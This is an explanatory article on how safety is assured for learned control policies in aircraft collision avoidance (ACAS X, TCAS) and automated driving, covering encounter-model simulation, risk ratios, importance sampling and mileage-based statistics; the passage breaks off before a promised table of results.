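# Safety assurance of learned policies in automated driving, aircraft collision avoidance and similar domains

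## Learned policies, and why driving and aircraft collision avoidance pose the same safety problem

A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions that is produced by training or numerical optimisation. In older control software, a programmer wrote each rule by hand. Learned policies now drive driverless taxis, and aviation authorities have accepted one as an international standard for telling airline pilots how to avoid mid-air collisions. Safety assurance means showing that such a system is safe enough to use, and engineers disagree about what evidence shows this when the policy is learned.

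Driving and aircraft collision avoidance are mathematically the same kind of problem, and they are hard to assure for much the same reasons, even though the systems operate differently. A car has to act many times a second for a whole trip, among pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, while a collision avoidance system is silent for almost all of a flight and matters mostly in the last minute before two aircraft would meet.

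### Sequential decision problems

In a sequential decision problem, each action changes the situation for the next one. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, and the *actions* are the choices available in it. A *transition* model gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. The *cost* measures how bad each event is. A *policy* assigns an action to every state, and the best policy has the lowest expected total cost. The policy and the world form a closed loop, because every action changes the policy's next input.

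In an example with made-up numbers, two aircraft are flying towards each other at the same height, two time steps from meeting. At each step, the system on board can stay silent or alert the pilot to climb. If it stays silent, the other aircraft has an even chance of drifting clear during that step. The risk of collision is 1% if the pilot starts to climb two steps out and 10% if the climb starts with one step left. The penalty is 1 for a collision and 0.1 for an alert.

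Working backwards from the last step gives the best policy. With one step left, staying silent has an expected cost of 0.5 and climbing has an expected cost of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the best action is to climb. With two steps left, climbing has an expected cost of 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11. Staying silent has no immediate cost and leads half the time to the one-step position, where the expected cost is 0.2, so its expected cost is 0.1. The best policy is therefore to wait one step and then climb if the other aircraft is still there. If the cost of an alert is cut to 0.0025, climbing at once has an expected cost of 0.0125 and waiting has one of about 0.051, so the best policy is to climb at once. Both policies follow from three probabilities and two costs, without anyone writing a rule about waiting.

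This backward calculation is dynamic programming. In general form, the lowest expected cost from state $s$ with $k$ steps to go is

$$J_k(s)=\min_a\Big[C(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,J_{k-1}(s')\Big],$$

where $C(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of action $a$ and $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that it leads to state $s'$.

### The ACAS X table

Large airliners have carried a hand-written collision avoidance system, TCAS II, since the 1990s. It projects both flight paths as straight lines, assumes that the pilot will respond after five seconds, and issues the mildest advisory (an instruction to climb, descend or level off) that keeps the aircraft far enough apart. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that TCAS II's many if-then rules interact so much that even a small change needs extensive analysis. The system also alerts too often. *ACAS X* (Rosenkrans,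 2014) reports that more than 80% of TCAS II alerts concerned aircraft that were safely and intentionally separated.

ACAS X is the family of systems meant to succeed TCAS, and ACAS Xa is the version for airliners. Its designers replaced TCAS's rules with a table of costs, which they computed in advance by dynamic programming. *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013) describes a development version whose state has five variables: the height difference between the aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time until they could come dangerously close, and the advisory already in force. Dividing these variables into a grid gives 15 million states. The worst event, a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, has a cost of 1. An alert has a cost of 0.0025, so one near mid-air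 collision counts as much as 400 alerts. Reversing an advisory has a cost of 0.008. The designers chose these values after several rounds of tuning.

The transition model must represent everything outside the system's control. In the ACAS X model, the other aircraft accelerates at random, up as often as down, and the pilot responds after a random delay.

All of this happens on the ground. In flight, the software estimates every second where both aircraft might be, looks up the cost of each advisory for those positions, and issues the advisory with the lowest average cost. In an example that Rosenkrans reports, issuing no advisory had a cost of 0.8 and levelling off had a cost of 0.1, so the system advised levelling off. Some costs are added only in flight, such as the one that rules out descend advisories near the ground. ACAS Xa is therefore a learned policy in the sense that it is optimised,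 but it contains no neural network.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Much of the research literature concerns a different design, ACAS Xu, which is the version for uncrewed aircraft and can also advise turns. Turn advisories require more state variables, and the turn table in an early version had 120 million states and five possible advisories: a gentle or sharp turn to the left or right, or no action. Even after designers thinned the table 180-fold, it took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified avionics.

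Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a neural network to reproduce the table, with an extra penalty for errors that would change which advisory ranked best. The network needed 2.4 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the table's size, but took 50 times as long to run. They restored the speed by dividing the work among 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

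These networks became a standard test problem for researchers who prove properties of software, and some of those researchers found encounters in which the networks fail. Results about the 45 networks do not apply to ACAS Xa. The networks compress an early prototype of ACAS Xu, as the title of Bak and Tran (2022), *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, indicates. Katz and colleagues, reviewing the systems that regulators have accepted, mention neural compression only as recent research.

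### How much of driving is learned

An automated driving system is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within stated conditions of place, speed, weather and traffic, called its operational design domain. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), engineers traditionally built these systems as a chain of separate parts. Perception finds the road and the things on it, prediction estimates where other road users will go, planning picks a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking.

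Learning was first established in perception and has since spread to prediction and planning. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a commercial fleet that uses it for all three. One component merges camera, lidar and radar data. Another, a vision-language model, handles unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own trajectories. Waymo trains these components together, then improves the driving by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in simulation with rewards and penalties. A smaller model, trained to imitate the large one, runs in the car.

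The driving decision itself is now learned, and most of the remaining hand-set limits are in a separate onboard layer. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that this layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic law, and describes the layer as "AI-based".

The label "end-to-end" causes some confusion because a developer can train all the parts of a system together and still have the finished system output objects and lanes that a separate layer can check. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* groups the two companies together because both train their models end to end. That is compatible with Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), in which Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, warns about competitors'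 growing reliance on single end-to-end systems.

A learned planner is not necessarily better than a textbook one. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) kept the perception of a research model called UniAD and replaced its learned planner with each of sixteen textbook planners in turn. In a photorealistic simulator, nine of the sixteen scored higher than UniAD's own planner. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of those, the best textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so the learned planner caused at least those crashes. However, a newer learned model scored higher than all sixteen on the same scenarios, and the textbook planner that did best here was not the best on other benchmarks.

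### Five problems in common

Neither domain has a written requirement for each behaviour. The designers of ACAS X specified costs and probabilities, and the behaviour followed from them. Katz and colleagues show a simplified policy with a notch where the best action is to issue no advisory, although a collision is imminent. Neither a climb nor a descent could still prevent the collision, so an alert would only add to the cost. This behaviour is logical, but no engineer specified it. Asmar and Kochenderfer concede that the cost table "is not directly informative to a human", and they had to plot the policy to see what it does. In driving, Waymo presents the lack of hand-written rules as an advantage, since large models let the data "rather than brittle human priors" determine what is relevant. Without such rules, testers have no list to check the car's behaviour against.

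The failures that matter most are also too rare to observe in any reasonable time. Jet airliners fly about 75 million hours a year worldwide and collide in mid-air about once in 650 million hours, or once in eight or nine years. A worse collision avoidance system could therefore stay in service for a long time before anyone could tell from the accident record. Cars crash far more often, but they encounter a wider range of situations. Waymo (2026) reports over 270 million autonomous miles, but says that nobody can find every edge case on the road, so it also relies on simulation.

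Small errors can also carry a policy into states it never trained on. A car that learned from recordings of human drivers has seen few examples of what to do half a metre too close to the kerb, because the humans were seldom there. If a slight steering error puts it there, its next decision is worse, and the error grows. *LaWanle* (2026) describes this compounding in policies cloned from human driving. The ACAS X table is less exposed to this problem, since dynamic programming computes a cost for every state on the grid. Trained policies for aircraft lack that coverage. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) tested policies that keep small drones apart when degraded satellite navigation makes their position data wrong. Correcting the policy's input for the worst plausible error cut near mid-air collisions by 90%, while constraining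 its actions brought no measurable gain.

Driving and collision avoidance policies both depend on a model of what other people will do. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS advisory. TCAS's logic did not allow for that. ACAS X replaces fixed assumptions with probabilities, which helps only to the extent that the probabilities match how real pilots behave. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a robotaxi that met a car creeping out of a driveway. At speeds above 40 miles per hour, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would pull out, plan around that prediction, and fail to avoid a collision when the car stopped instead.

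The last shared problem is that policies change after approval, and evidence about the old policy may not hold for the new one. Zoox had its crash on 8 April 2025, cleared a software update a week later, and had the update running on all its vehicles on public roads by 17 April. Waymo routinely retrains its driver on events from its own fleet. In aviation, updating ACAS X is technically easy, because a manufacturer only has to load a new table. It is harder to decide whether the new table is better. The original tuning alternated between simulation and adjustment for 15 months.

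### From errors per decision to risk per trip

It is tempting to get round these problems by measuring how often the policy decides correctly. Suppose it errs in 0.1% of decisions and a trip takes 100 decisions. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1-0.999^{100}\approx 0.095,$$

or about 9.5%. Over 1,000 decisions it is 63%. Even this simple sum shows that 99.9% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. But the errors of a policy in a closed loop are not independent, and the true figure can lie well to either side.

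It can be much worse because one error makes the next more likely. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard result. If a policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that its human teacher visits, its expected number of mistakes over $T$ steps can reach the order of $T^2\epsilon$, because a mistake takes it out of those states. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition. The first error comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$, and in the worst case the policy errs at every step after that. With the numbers above, independent errors would mean an average of 0.1 bad decisions per trip. If every decision after the first error is also bad, the average is about 4.9, and doubling the length of the trip nearly quadruples it.

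In real driving, errors usually do less harm, because a driver can correct most small drifts. Ross and colleagues show that if each mistake adds only a bounded loss before recovery, the total added loss grows only in proportion to $\epsilon T$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches and $T$ is the number of steps. Their method, DAgger, aims to keep $\epsilon$ low by training the policy on those states. The policy drives, an expert labels each state it reached with the correct action, and the next round of training includes the labeled states.

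Errors can also cluster. For example, if they all occur on the 1% of trips made in heavy rain, and 10% of decisions on those trips are wrong, the average error rate is still 0.1%. But 99 trips in 100 contain no errors, and the remaining one is probably dangerous.

Errors also differ greatly in their consequences. The single large network that Julian and colleagues trained disagreed with its table in 2.02% of states. By the calculation above, that rate would produce a disagreement in 87% of encounters lasting 100 decisions. Yet in 1.5 million simulated encounters the network had fewer near mid-air collisions than the table (1.27 per 10,000 against 1.55), probably because it gave smoother advice between the grid points. They then trained the 45 small networks to match a revised table. The first set had more near mid-air collisions than that table (1.85 against 1.47), and only a retrained set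 matched it (1.45). The 2.02% figure counts every grid state equally, however often aircraft enter it, so it could not have been used to predict these results.

Driving research has run into a similar problem with open-loop tests, which replay recorded traffic and compare each plan with what the human driver did. The plan never affects what happens next. *ContinualDrive* (2026) used such a test as a release check on 12 updated versions of a learned planner. Six passed, but all 12 drove worse in closed-loop simulation than the version they were meant to replace. One update brought the planned path 1.5 metres closer to the human's on average but lowered the closed-loop score from 0.528 to 0.454.

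Better open-loop measures narrow the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found that newer scores, which reward staying on the road and avoiding collisions, ranked eight driving models in nearly the same order as closed-loop tests did (a rank correlation of 0.90). Eight is a small sample, and even a correct ranking would not show how often the best model crashes, which a regulator or a passenger needs to know.

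### Six answers

Engineers therefore rely mainly on six other approaches. The first is closed-loop simulation, in which they run the policy through millions of encounters generated by a statistical model of recorded traffic and count the failures. The second is to put the system into service and compare its crash record with that of human drivers or of the system it replaced. The third is an attempt to prove mathematically that, under stated assumptions, the policy can never cause a collision. The fourth, run-time assurance, leaves the policy unchanged and adds a simpler, trusted monitor that switches to a safe backup when a limit is near. The fifth, development assurance, is the traditional approach in aviation and relies on a controlled, documented and traceable development process. The sixth is a safety case, in which the developer uses claims and evidence to construct a structured argument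 that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

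## Testing against a statistical model of encounters

Aviation engineers have tested collision avoidance systems in simulation since the early 1980s, when the American research organisation MITRE developed the method for TCAS. Katz and colleagues report that the ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters in its two main development tests. That is enough to check the simulator and expose software faults, but test flights alone cannot measure the risk of collision, because near mid-air collisions are rare even among close encounters and test crews have to keep a safe distance. Radar stations record millions of hours of ordinary traffic, and if engineers can use those records to build a model that generates realistic encounters in the right proportions, they can run a system through millions of them and measure the risk before any passenger flies with it.

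The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which did much of the early work on ACAS X, rely on this approach. Kuchar's *Safety Analysis Methodology for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Collision Avoidance Systems* describes the procedure, which American and international standards bodies have accepted for safety studies.

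### From radar tracks to a risk ratio

Building an encounter model starts with searching radar tracks for pairs of aircraft that came close. *Description of Collision Avoidance Fast-time Evaluator (CAFE) Revised Encounter Model for Europe* (Dean, del Hierro Mosteiro and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that draws on over 12 million flight hours from six air traffic control organisations in nine countries. According to EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), those hours contained about 1.6 million encounters that might have set off a safety alert. Only 22,876 were close enough to include in the version of the model for safety studies.

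Engineers then have to remove the effects of TCAS from the records. Most airliners already carry it, so some of the recorded pilots were following its instructions to avoid each other. If those manoeuvres stayed in the data, the simulated aircraft would avoid each other even with no system on board, and any system tested would seem to do little good. Kuchar's remedy is to run the recorded tracks through the TCAS software, find the point where it would have issued an advisory, and continue both flight paths from there as if no advisory had been issued.

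The next step is to fit a Bayesian network, which stores how the probability of each variable depends on the others. Aircraft at high altitude tend to fly faster, for example, so a model that drew altitude and speed independently would generate encounters that never happen. For its safety study, EUROCONTROL also set the horizontal miss distance in every generated encounter below 500 feet. TCAS II and ACAS Xa give only vertical advisories, so the outcome then depends on whether those advisories keep the aircraft apart vertically.

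The simulation also needs a model of how pilots respond to advisories. In the standard model, the pilot waits five seconds after the first advisory, then accelerates at a quarter of *g* until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If the advisory changes, the pilot responds after 2.5 seconds. In a second model, the pilot ignores every advisory.

The simulator flies each encounter twice from the same starting positions, once without the system and once with it. Suppose that 1,000 encounters end in a near mid-air collision without the system. With it, 30 of them still do, and so do 10 encounters that would otherwise have passed safely. The risk ratio is

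$$R=\frac{N_{\text{unresolved}}+N_{\text{induced}}}{N_{\text{without}}}=\frac{30+10}{1000}=4\%.$$

Developers usually pay more attention to the 10 induced cases, because the system itself caused them.

A ratio of this kind holds only for the conditions of the run. To get an overall risk, analysts weight each situation $s$ (say, cloud, an unequipped intruder and a slow pilot) by how often it occurs:

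$$P(\text{NMAC})=\sum_s P(\text{NMAC}\mid s)\,P(s),$$

where NMAC stands for a near mid-air collision. The weights come from a fault tree, which is a diagram of the failures and events that can lead to a collision. The European fault tree for TCAS has 61 event probabilities. Analysts can change any of them, such as the share of slow pilots, without running new simulations.

Pilots stop trusting a system that alerts too often, so engineers count its advisories, preferably in recorded encounters, as well as estimating its risk ratio. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) used more than 100,000 encounters from 21 busy areas around US airports. The first three versions of the ACAS X table alerted less often than TCAS but ordered more climbs and descents, which disrupt traffic most. The team raised the penalty for alerting and added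 another that grew with the change in vertical speed an advisory required. The ninth version gave 50% fewer alerts than TCAS and 28% fewer disruptive ones, and its risk ratio on the US encounter model was 1.48%, compared with 3.60% for TCAS.

### EUROCONTROL's test of ACAS Xa

In June 2022 EUROCONTROL published a comparison of ACAS Xa with TCAS II version 7.1, for use by the European Union's aviation safety regulator. For the safety study, EUROCONTROL generated 9 million encounters and ran them with various combinations of equipment and pilot behaviour. The roughly 140 million runs took about three months of cloud computing. EUROCONTROL estimates the equivalent exposure at about 30 billion flight hours, which would take the world's jet airliners 400 years to fly at their present rate.

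| Measure | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio, all encounters, pilots comply | 4.9% | 3.7–4.2% |
| Risk ratio, both aircraft equipped, one pilot does not comply | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Risk ratio, both equipped, pilots comply, 5,000–13,500 feet | 0.36% | 0.40–0.46% |
| Advisories in 12 million recorded flight hours | 1,624 | 638 |
| Very close recorded encounters with no corrective advisory (out of 86) | 2 | 13 |
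| Recorded encounters with a detour of over 300 feet in height, one aircraft unequipped | 71 | 99 |

Without a collision avoidance system, the generated encounters contained 3,835 near mid-air collisions. TCAS II left about 188 of them. ACAS Xa left about 161 if the other aircraft did not broadcast its satellite position and about 142 if it did. EUROCONTROL gives the safety gain as 16% without the broadcast and 24% with it.

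Almost all of this gain comes from encounters with aircraft that have no collision avoidance system. When both aircraft are equipped and both pilots comply, ACAS Xa and TCAS II each leave less than 0.2% of the original risk, and EUROCONTROL found no significant overall difference between them. When one pilot ignores the advisories, the risk is about 47% lower with ACAS Xa than with TCAS II. A likely reason is that ACAS Xa's table allows for random movements by the other aircraft, so the system depends less on cooperation.

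ACAS Xa also issued about 60% fewer advisories in the recorded traffic. The reduction was 86% in encounters where one aircraft levels off 1,000 feet above or below another, the main source of unwanted advisories in Europe. The overall reduction was about 45% in generated encounters.

ACAS Xa did worse between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft were equipped. EUROCONTROL traced the problem to vertical chases, in which both aircraft are climbing or both are descending. ACAS Xa sometimes gave a level-off advisory that took one aircraft through the other's altitude and left them too close. EUROCONTROL notes that the loss is at most 0.1 percentage points, while the gain when one pilot disobeys is 1.8 points. The overall gain is larger than the loss if pilots disobey in more than about one encounter in 18, and studies of real operations suggest that they do.

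The missing advisories in very close encounters are harder to dismiss. A European research programme had listed requirements "to be absolutely satisfied" by ACAS Xa, including a corrective advisory in at least 95% of such encounters. ACAS Xa issued one in 85%. The encounters without one all involved aircraft that were converging very slowly, and the simulations showed no substantial effect on collision risk. Two industry working groups accepted the shortfall in exchange for fewer alerts.

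ACAS Xa at least partly met seven of the ten top-priority criteria, at least partly missed two, and showed no significant difference on the tenth. EUROCONTROL recommended acceptance, with monitoring from the first day in service. It had treated the criteria as guidance because their writers meant them for the development phase. The recommendation looks reasonable on the numbers, but it depended on a judgement, which could not be derived from the simulation results, about which failures mattered.

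One result also casts doubt on the generated encounters. ACAS Xa caused 39% more height detours of over 300 feet than TCAS II in recorded traffic, but 24% fewer in generated traffic. EUROCONTROL trusted the recordings because they are less open to distortion. But recordings contain too few dangerous encounters to measure collision risk, so the risk ratios can't be checked against them.

### One system, three encounter models

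An earlier study, *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009), shows more clearly how much the results depend on the encounter model. It tested TCAS on a new US model and compared the results with those from two older models. The risk ratios for the same version of TCAS, 7.0, were:

| Encounter | New US model | European model | Older US model |
|---|---|---|---|
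| Both aircraft equipped, both pilots comply | 1.61% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Both equipped, one pilot ignores advisories | 9.85% | 23.1% | 9.0% |
| Other aircraft unequipped | 12.46% | 23.1% | 9.3% |

TCAS leaves 9% of the risk from an unequipped aircraft in one model and 23% in another. Espindle and colleagues partly explain the difference. TCAS has more trouble predicting the height of an aircraft that is climbing or descending, and between 60% and 75% of aircraft in the new US model fly level, compared with 35% to 55% in the European one. In the US model, the TCAS risk ratio was 10.81% when the unequipped aircraft flew level and 16.10% when it did not. But if only 45% of those aircraft flew level, the weighted average of these two figures would be only about 13.7%. Most of the gap between 12% in the US model and 23% in the European one must therefore come from other differences between the models.

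The encounter rates differ even more. The US data contained 0.0163 encounters per flight hour, or one every 61 hours, and the European data 0.0023, or one every 432 hours. The probability that an encounter becomes a near mid-air collision without TCAS is nearly the same, at 0.0030 in the US and 0.0028 in Europe. Multiplying the encounter rate by this probability gives one near mid-air collision per 20,000 flight hours in the US and one per 155,000 in Europe. Espindle and colleagues attribute the difference to denser traffic, different control procedures and more light aircraft flying under visual flight rules in the US. They also warn that airliners have fewer encounters than the average US aircraft.

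The encounter rate cancels out of a risk ratio because it multiplies the risk with and without the system equally. A risk ratio is therefore the better figure for comparing two systems, although it still depends on the mix of encounters. Estimating the number of collisions per flight hour also requires the encounter rate, and any error in the rate causes a proportional error in the estimate.

The advantage of ACAS X over TCAS has also varied with the encounter model. Holland and colleagues found 59% less risk with ACAS X on US encounters, while nine years later EUROCONTROL found 16% to 24% less on European ones. The comparison is not exact because the software changed in between. But the designers had tuned ACAS X on the US model, and a policy usually performs best on the kind of traffic used to tune it.

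EUROCONTROL's totals imply that TCAS II leaves about 12% of the risk in encounters with unequipped aircraft, which is reassuringly close to the figure from the new US model. The two models share a mathematical structure but use different radar data.

Espindle and colleagues also tried to reproduce individual events. They took 518 recorded encounters around Boston in which TCAS had given a particular kind of advisory, and replayed the radar tracks in their simulator. About half of the replays produced no advisory, and only about a quarter produced the right type of first advisory at about the right time. Radar measures each aircraft's position only about once every five seconds, and the smoothed tracks lack detail that an advisory can depend on. Espindle and colleagues expected that adding small random variations to the tracks would help. A simulator can fail to reproduce single events and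 still get the averages right, but this result shows how sensitive the advisories are to small differences in the input.

### How many runs are enough

Each simulated encounter either ends in the event of interest or does not, so the number of events follows a binomial distribution. If the event has probability $p$ and engineers run $N$ encounters, the standard error of their estimate, as a fraction of $p$, is

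$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}.$$

A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 occurrences of the event, or $Np=100$ for $N$ runs and an event probability of $p$. If $p$ is one in a million, that takes 100 million runs.

In the US model, the probability of a near mid-air collision without any collision avoidance system is 0.003 per encounter, and about 33,000 runs are enough to estimate this probability. With TCAS on both aircraft and both pilots complying, the probability falls to about 0.00005, and the number of runs needed rises to about 2 million. Comparing two good systems takes even more runs. EUROCONTROL estimated that it would need about 420 million encounters to distinguish ACAS Xa from TCAS II at high altitude when both aircraft are equipped.

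Testing both systems on exactly the same encounters can reduce the number of runs needed to compare them. Encounters in which both succeed or both fail cancel out, so the comparison depends only on those in which one succeeds and the other fails.

Importance sampling saves far more. Engineers generate dangerous encounters more often than they occur in reality and then give each one less weight. If $f(x)$ is the natural probability density of encounter $x$ and $g(x)$ is the density in the test, the estimate is

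$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}\,I(x_i),$$

where $I(x_i)$ is 1 if the encounter ends in a near mid-air collision and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the one-in-a-million event happens only in a certain kind of encounter, which makes up one in 10,000 of the total. Within that kind, its probability is one in 100. If engineers generate nothing else and multiply the result by 1/10,000, they need about 10,000 runs instead of 100 million.

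In practice, testers do not know exactly which encounters are dangerous. Espindle and colleagues first ran a million ordinary encounters to see which ones TCAS failed to resolve. They then set the horizontal miss distance below 500 feet in 95% of the test encounters and left 5% for everything else. The weighted estimate settled at 0.0030, the same value as the ordinary estimate, after a fraction of the runs. The remaining 5% is important because a failure in a rarely sampled region carries a large weight. If the test happens to include such a failure, the estimate jumps, and if it includes none, the estimate is too low. Katz and colleagues describe the cross-entropy method, which reduces the guesswork in choosing $g$ by adjusting it over several rounds.

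Adaptive stress testing has a different aim, which is to find the most likely ways for a system to fail. A reinforcement learning program takes control of everything random in the simulation, such as the other aircraft's accelerations and the pilot's delay. It earns a reward for causing a near mid-air collision and pays a penalty for every improbable step, so it looks for

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t)\quad\text{subject to a failure},$$

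where $x_t$ is the set of random events at step $t$. Collision avoidance was one of its first uses. In 2015 Ritchie Lee and colleagues tried it on a prototype of ACAS X, and it was better than plain random sampling both at finding near mid-air collisions and at finding probable ones. In 2018 Mark Koren and colleagues applied it to a simulated car approaching pedestrians at a crossing. The method gives engineers specific failures to study, but it does not measure how often the system fails, and a search that finds nothing is no guarantee, because it does not cover every possibility.

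More runs reduce only the sampling error, and a single unforeseen type of encounter could still change the result. EUROCONTROL's safety simulations contained more than 2,000 near mid-air collisions, equivalent to over 1,000 years of operation. EUROCONTROL estimates that this makes the risk ratio accurate to about 0.1 percentage points, and that nobody can reasonably distinguish two figures that differ by that much or less. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, the risk ratio rose from 0.36% to at most 0.46%. The statistical confidence is above 99%, but the difference is no larger than that 0.1-point margin. The overall improvement of 0.7 to 1.2 points is well outside the margin.

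### Sensor noise, real pilots and future traffic

Critics of the method can object that some real sensors are less accurate than the simulated ones. EUROCONTROL repeated its safety runs with the largest sensor errors that the standards allow, and the overall result held. But between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, in encounters with aircraft that did not broadcast their position, the risk with ACAS Xa was 39% higher than with TCAS II, with 94% confidence. EUROCONTROL responds that real errors may well be smaller and that real traffic includes many aircraft that do broadcast their position.

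The software that tracks other aircraft has had tens of thousands of flight hours of testing, compared with the equivalent of billions for the part that chooses advisories. Two recent faults in TCAS equipment involved surveillance and tracking and took more than a year to find and correct.

Pilot behaviour is a bigger difficulty, because simulated pilots either comply perfectly or do nothing, while real pilots can be slow, overreact or do the opposite of the system's instruction. Monitoring in Europe between 2001 and 2005 found that an unexpectedly high number of pilots responded to "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" by changing their vertical speed in the wrong direction. Version 7.1 of TCAS replaced that phrase with "Level off, level off". Researchers usually address the difficulty by simulating perfect compliance and no response, then calculating the risk for every mixture of the two. Espindle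 and colleagues did this for the upgrade from version 7.0 to 7.1 and found that it improved safety whatever the share of pilots who complied. That is a good argument for the upgrade, but it leaves out pilots who manoeuvre the wrong way.

Traffic also changes after engineers record it. EUROCONTROL's data come almost entirely from 2015 and 2016. It argued that the pandemic had kept traffic in 2022 at a similar level, but that argument applies only for a short time. Air traffic controllers in Maastricht listed several changes since the previous European model: aircraft cruise higher, low-cost airlines descend more slowly, and new warning tools let controllers resolve conflicts sooner. Dean and colleagues add that their model covers only pairs of aircraft, at least one of which is under air traffic control.

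New types of aircraft have no traffic records. When Lincoln Laboratory studied TCAS for Global Hawk, a large military drone that climbs steeply, it planned to make climbing and descending encounters more likely in an existing model and test TCAS on both the original and the changed version. The missing data probably matter little if the results agree, but if they differ, someone has to fly the aircraft to collect more data.

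The history of TCAS shows both the value and the limits of this method. In early 2000, European modelling showed that TCAS could fail to reverse an advisory when the other aircraft did not cooperate. Investigators believe this flaw contributed to a near-collision over Japan in January 2001, which injured people on board, and to the Überlingen collision in July 2002. The correction came years later, in version 7.1. However, EUROCONTROL says its previous encounter model did not adequately represent encounters like Überlingen. Engineers now test such cases separately, using models that generate only vertical chases. US tests on one of these models found ACAS Xa more than three times as safe as TCAS II.

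### Simulated traffic for driving

Simulated driving needs a different kind of traffic model. In the aircraft simulations, the other aircraft follows a path set by the encounter model and leaves it only to obey its own advisory. This is acceptable for an encounter that lasts one minute in open sky. On a road, a simulated driver who followed a fixed path would hit the back of any test car that braked earlier than the car in the recording. Developers therefore train neural networks on recorded traffic to choose each road user's next movement based on what is happening around it, and run these networks in a closed loop with the policy under test.

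The best-known public measure of realism is the Sim Agents Challenge, which Waymo started in 2023. A traffic model receives about one second of a recorded scene and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The scoring compares the speeds, accelerations, distances between road users, collisions and departures from the road in these versions with those in the recording. The maximum score is 1, and the leading models of 2025 scored about 0.79.

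A high score means that the traffic moves realistically for eight seconds. It is weak evidence about crash rates, because crashes are so rare in the recordings that a model could generate ten times too many or too few dangerous situations with little effect on its score. Aviation has the same difficulty with rare events, but its engineers can collect close encounters from millions of flight hours and check how often each kind occurs. Until driving simulators pass a similar check, they are more useful for comparing two versions of a policy, or for finding faults in one, than for estimating its crash rate.

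## Judging a policy by its record in service

Driving simulators are not yet good at estimating crash rates, but once a fleet is on the road, anyone with its crash reports and mileage can calculate the rate directly. Real traffic contains pedestrians, rain and bad drivers in their true proportions, so nobody has to model them. Operators of driverless fleets are the best-known advocates of this kind of evidence, above all Waymo, which publishes its crash rates next to those of human drivers and concludes that its cars are "already making roads safer". Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of American state highway safety offices, also argues, in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, for judging these technologies by data from millions of miles rather than by "a single viral video".

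Because the worst accidents are so rare, a fleet has to drive a very long way before its record says much about them.

### How many miles are enough

If a fleet's true death rate is $p$ per mile, the probability that it drives $n$ miles without a death is $(1-p)^n$, which is very close to $e^{-pn}$. A fleet with this rate could have a clean record by luck. To make that luck improbable, say 5%, the distance must satisfy

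$$e^{-pn}=0.05,\qquad n=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{p}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

After $3/p$ miles without a death, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the fleet's death rate is below $p$ per mile. A fleet with rate $p$ would average three deaths over that distance and have about a 5% chance of having none. If the rate were higher, a clean record would be even less likely.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

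If the fleet has one death, the required mileage rises from $3/p$ to about $4.7/p$, or 435 million miles. With two deaths, it is $6.3/p$, or 578 million miles.

It takes much longer to show that a fleet is better than human drivers when the improvement is small. If the human rate is $p$ and the fleet's true rate is $\lambda$, the distance needed for 95% confidence, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, is roughly

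$$n=\lambda\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{p-\lambda}\right)^2.$$

For a 20% improvement in the death rate this comes to 11 billion miles. For a 5% improvement it comes to 215 billion, because the two rates are so close. Kalra and Paddock's results for deaths, injuries and crashes were:

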